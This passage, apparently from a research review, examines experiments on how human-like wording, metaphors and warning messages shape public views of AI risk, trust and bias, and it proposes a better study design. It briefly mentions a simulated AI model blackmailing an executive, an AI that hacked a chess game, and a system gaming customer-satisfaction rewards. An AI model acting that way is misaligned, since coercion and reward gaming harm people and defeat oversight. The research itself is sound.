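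The versions used different verbs, such as "craft" or "produce" for what a model does with content, and differed in whether they described the model as acting by itself or people as using it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States and excluded those who did badly on a reading test, leaving 815. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and then answered more questions. These covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

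The wording made little or no difference. On losing control, for instance, the effects of the two wordings differed by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

To interpret such small differences, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. A Bayes factor can support the hypothesis that wording has no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only give a reason to reject it. For losing control, the factor was 7.14 in favour of no effect, meaning the results were about seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made some. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 88%.

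By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, a factor above 10 is strong evidence, and anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. It was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

These factors depend on how large "some effect" is assumed to be. Hou and colleagues assumed that a real effect would typically be about an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. Metaphors in political messages have had much smaller effects on average, so that is a lot to expect from a change of wording. In a further check, they looked at each technology separately and halved the assumed size. The number of results favouring no effect then fell from 17 out of 26 to 5, and the rest were inconclusive. No result favoured an effect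 under either assumption. The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but a small one is still possible. Hou and colleagues add that people who read such wording for years might respond differently.

The experiment can't show much about understanding, because it excluded the people who had understood least. Each version started with 200 readers. Of those who read about language models, 175 remained in the human-like group and 162 in the plainer one. Human-like wording may have made these articles easier to follow, but the difference could also be due to chance, and the articles about recommendation systems showed no similar difference.

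An earlier experiment on trust had a similar result. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of invented products, such as two systems that give legal recommendations. One product in each pair had a human-like description and the other a plainer one. When asked which they would trust for their own use, people chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time.

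People did favour human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both rounds of the experiment, and plainer descriptions of drones in the first round only. With so many comparisons, a few such differences could easily arise by chance. Participants also had to choose a product even if they trusted neither, and some said they had picked the one that would do less damage if it failed.

### Machine, tool or companion

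Changing what people learn about AI can have a clearer effect than changing only the wording. Cheng and colleagues could show only a correlation between people's metaphors for AI and how much they trust it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) could test for a cause because they ran an experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*.

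Chen and colleagues made three short videos about language models, with the same narrator and the same introduction to how models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The researchers assigned 470 Americans to watch one of the videos or none, then asked them to what extent they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

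People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second study of 604 people found the same result nine months later. The machine and tool videos didn't change these ratings. But in the second study, people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on a language model's answer when it was logically inconsistent.

Part of the main result is unsurprising, because the companion video described language models as having intentions and viewers then answered questions about intentions. But they also rated the models' emotional capacities higher, so an explainer who talks at length about what an AI system wants may leave people worrying about its emotions, which are irrelevant. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about mental capacities, so their experiment can't show whether an occasional "thinks" has the same effect.

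### What a frightening text changed

Hou and colleagues also checked whether one reading session could change anyone's views at all. They gave 97 people a packet they called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened an executive with blackmail.

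The table shows how average answers changed in all five groups, in points on five-point scales.

| What people read | Agreement that people could lose control | Confidence in safety testing | Positive view of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plainer wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
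| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| The Doomsday packet | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with a control group's. After reading, the readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

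In the first column, agreement with statements about losing control fell in every group, even among people who read the warnings, probably because the statements changed and not because people became less worried. Before reading, people were asked whether they agreed, for example, that AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept. Afterwards they were asked whether they agreed, for example, that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell least among the Doomsday readers, so their packet may have made them more worried than they would otherwise have been, but Hou and colleagues didn't test that difference.

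The questions about safety testing also changed, but harder questions are unlikely to explain why confidence fell among the Doomsday readers, because it rose in the other four groups.

The articles' subject also seems to have mattered more than their wording. People who read about language models ended up about 0.4 points higher on losing control than those who read about recommendation systems. That gap was much larger than the one between the two wordings.

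One of the paper's claims about the Doomsday packet doesn't match the statistic reported for it. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases they used. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the Doomsday readers used more of these phrases afterwards, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which is inconclusive on their own scale. In the next paragraph, they describe a slightly larger factor, 2.893, as weak evidence. The result is missing from their tables of Bayes factors, so either the number or the description could be wrong. Participants also described a different picture the second time, which might have affected their choice of words.

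The experiment also cannot show which part of the packet changed people's views, because the packet included expert opinion and reports of what AI systems had done as well as a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

A much shorter warning had less effect in an experiment from March 2020. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults. Some read that AI could "spell the end of humanity", some that it could solve many of the world's problems, some read both and some neither. Support for AI averaged 2.41 out of 4 after the warning, 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the warning and the hopeful sentence was statistically significant.

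Pictures of villainous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films had no clear effect on their own. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the pictures appeared with the warning. Bingaman and colleagues call the warning a "Pandora's box" frame, but the text participants read didn't mention a box, so this tested a blunt prediction rather than a metaphor.

### Why "echo" and "amplify"?

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that researches how to communicate about social issues, has tested metaphors for AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, focus groups and surveys with 8,255 people, mostly from 2022 to 2024. FrameWorks wanted to help the public see that AI can reproduce society's biases and to build support for regulation, so the metaphors were about bias, not loss of control.

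FrameWorks began by trying seven metaphors in interviews.

| AI is like | What the comparison is meant to convey |
|---|---|
| An amplifier | AI makes the biases in its data louder |
| Steroids | AI strengthens biases, and has side effects |
| A telescope | AI magnifies biases and can distort the picture |
| Guessing the plot of a film | AI learns familiar patterns, including who looks like the "bad guy" |
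| A credit score | AI judges people by records that reflect past discrimination |
| A rigged game | AI favours whoever its designers favoured |
| A saw cutting a groove | A small error at the start takes AI further and further off course |

Later it tried others, including an echo, data mining, and a machine that shreds data and tapes the pieces back together. It recommended "echo" and "amplify", everyday words that people already use about more than sound. Both also imply that the bias comes from outside the machine, since an echo needs an original sound and an amplifier needs an input. People in the interviews could work this out for the amplifier, and they went on to suggest remedies such as regulation and better training for programmers.

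The survey results are less impressive. FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement compares people who read each message with people who read nothing.

| Message | Belief | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Amplify" | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| "Amplify" | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (not significant at the 5% level) |
| "Echo" | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (not significant) |
| "Echo", with a point about who holds power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

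The echo metaphor had a significant effect only in a message that also described how powerful people control society. That description may have contributed more to the effect than the metaphor did. FrameWorks recommends using the two together, partly because people might otherwise think that AI echoes the prejudices of individual programmers.

Because the control group read nothing, the surveys can't separate the effect of a metaphor from the effect of learning that AI can be biased. FrameWorks also tested a mostly literal explanation, that AI is only as good as its data and can reproduce the biases in it. Two versions of this explanation lowered agreement that AI is unbiased (by about 3%) and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm (by about 3% to 7%), though not all of these changes were statistically significant. The "amplify" metaphor may therefore work no better than a literal explanation.

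FrameWorks also tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, and the supplement gives figures only for those that support its recommendations. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance.

### Is it a success if people worry less?

FrameWorks also recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are. In interviews and focus groups, some people first said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. After reading the definition, they were "seemingly reassured".

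FrameWorks counts this as a success because people then paid more attention to bias and to what society can do about it, but someone who thinks loss of control is a serious danger would count it as a failure. Whether a description "works" depends on what the people using it want to achieve.

We can judge this result without agreeing on the size of the risk by asking whether people drew a correct inference. They seem to have concluded that a system without consciousness can't take over. That doesn't follow, because the argument about unintended goals doesn't require consciousness. But their original fear may have rested on the same mistake, if they were imagining a conscious machine that decides to conquer people. The definition may have removed a bad reason for fear without giving them grounds for confidence.

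FrameWorks' description of AI is also becoming outdated. Its surveys treated the belief that AI "does not need human input" as a misconception. People do design and run AI systems, but the correction fits software that scores loan applications better than it fits an agent that works for hours with nobody checking each step.

### Which dangers would people act on?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction won't get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They want governments to guard against catastrophic AI risks, but they think campaigns should start with harms that people can easily relate to their own lives.

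In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times on average. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as most compelling and how often as least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came next, followed by inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

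This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them would persuade people to act. Someone willing to sign a petition about all six dangers would still have to call one message the least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme", but a ranking can't support that conclusion. They had no control group and didn't record whether anyone acted. In their focus groups, people cared about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so even the top-ranked theme might not lead to much political action.

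The scores could also depend heavily on particular sentences. One message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. A different set of three messages about existential risk might have scored higher or lower.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Hou and colleagues' Doomsday readers did change their views after several pages of warnings, which counts against the idea that people reject such messages. But those readers were paid and had to pass a test, while most people can stop reading.

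Another possible reason for the low scores is that a short message about extinction can't explain how it would happen, whereas nearly everyone can see how AI might take a job. The test compared different dangers, not different explanations of the same one, so it doesn't show whether the King Midas analogy works better than the gorilla analogy.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these researchers tested whether people understand loss of control better from an analogy or from a literal explanation. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that did, though one may exist elsewhere.

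Two other surveys come close in some respects. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers gave each of 111 AI experts one of four passages, three of them warnings by different writers. The passages differed in author, argument and style, so the survey can't isolate the effect of an analogy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people at a Harvard book talk how large the risk is and how much priority it deserves. Comparing answers from before and after a talk can show that views changed, but not which part of the talk changed them.

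A better experiment could assign people at random to one of five texts of equal length.

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | An article about AI that doesn't mention risk |
| 2 | A literal explanation of how training can produce unintended goals |
| 3 | A shorter literal explanation, with the dog-breeding analogy |
| 4 | The same, with dog breeding and a school that rewards test scores, and a request to say what they have in common |
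| 5 | The same, with the case of the AI model that hacked a chess game |

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether an analogy is more useful than the same number of words of literal detail. Researchers should write several versions of each text, so the result doesn't depend on one well-written paragraph.

The main questions should ask people to apply the explanation to something new. For example, a question could describe a company that rewards a customer-service system whenever customers say they are satisfied, then ask how the system might get high scores while doing something the company doesn't want. A good answer would be that it might promise refunds the company doesn't give.

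Other questions should test for false inferences, such as that a system must be conscious to resist being switched off, or that AI will become loyal because dogs did. An analogy might improve answers to the earlier questions but worsen answers to these, which a single overall score would not show. Sceptics and people worried about AI could write the questions together, since they can agree on what the argument implies even if they disagree about whether it is right. Researchers could measure belief, worry and willingness to act separately.

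Before giving people the analogy, researchers could also teach half of them what dog breeders can and can't control, to see whether the lesson improves their answers about AI. A second test a few weeks later would show whether any benefit lasts.

Smaller effects take more people to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect size. If an analogy helped as much as comparing cases does in the fairest tests of learning, an effect size of 0.37, about 115 people per group would be enough. Detecting the average effect of metaphor in political messages, 0.11, would take about 1,300 per group. A study with 400 people per group could probably show whether an analogy improves understanding, but it could easily miss a change in attitudes.
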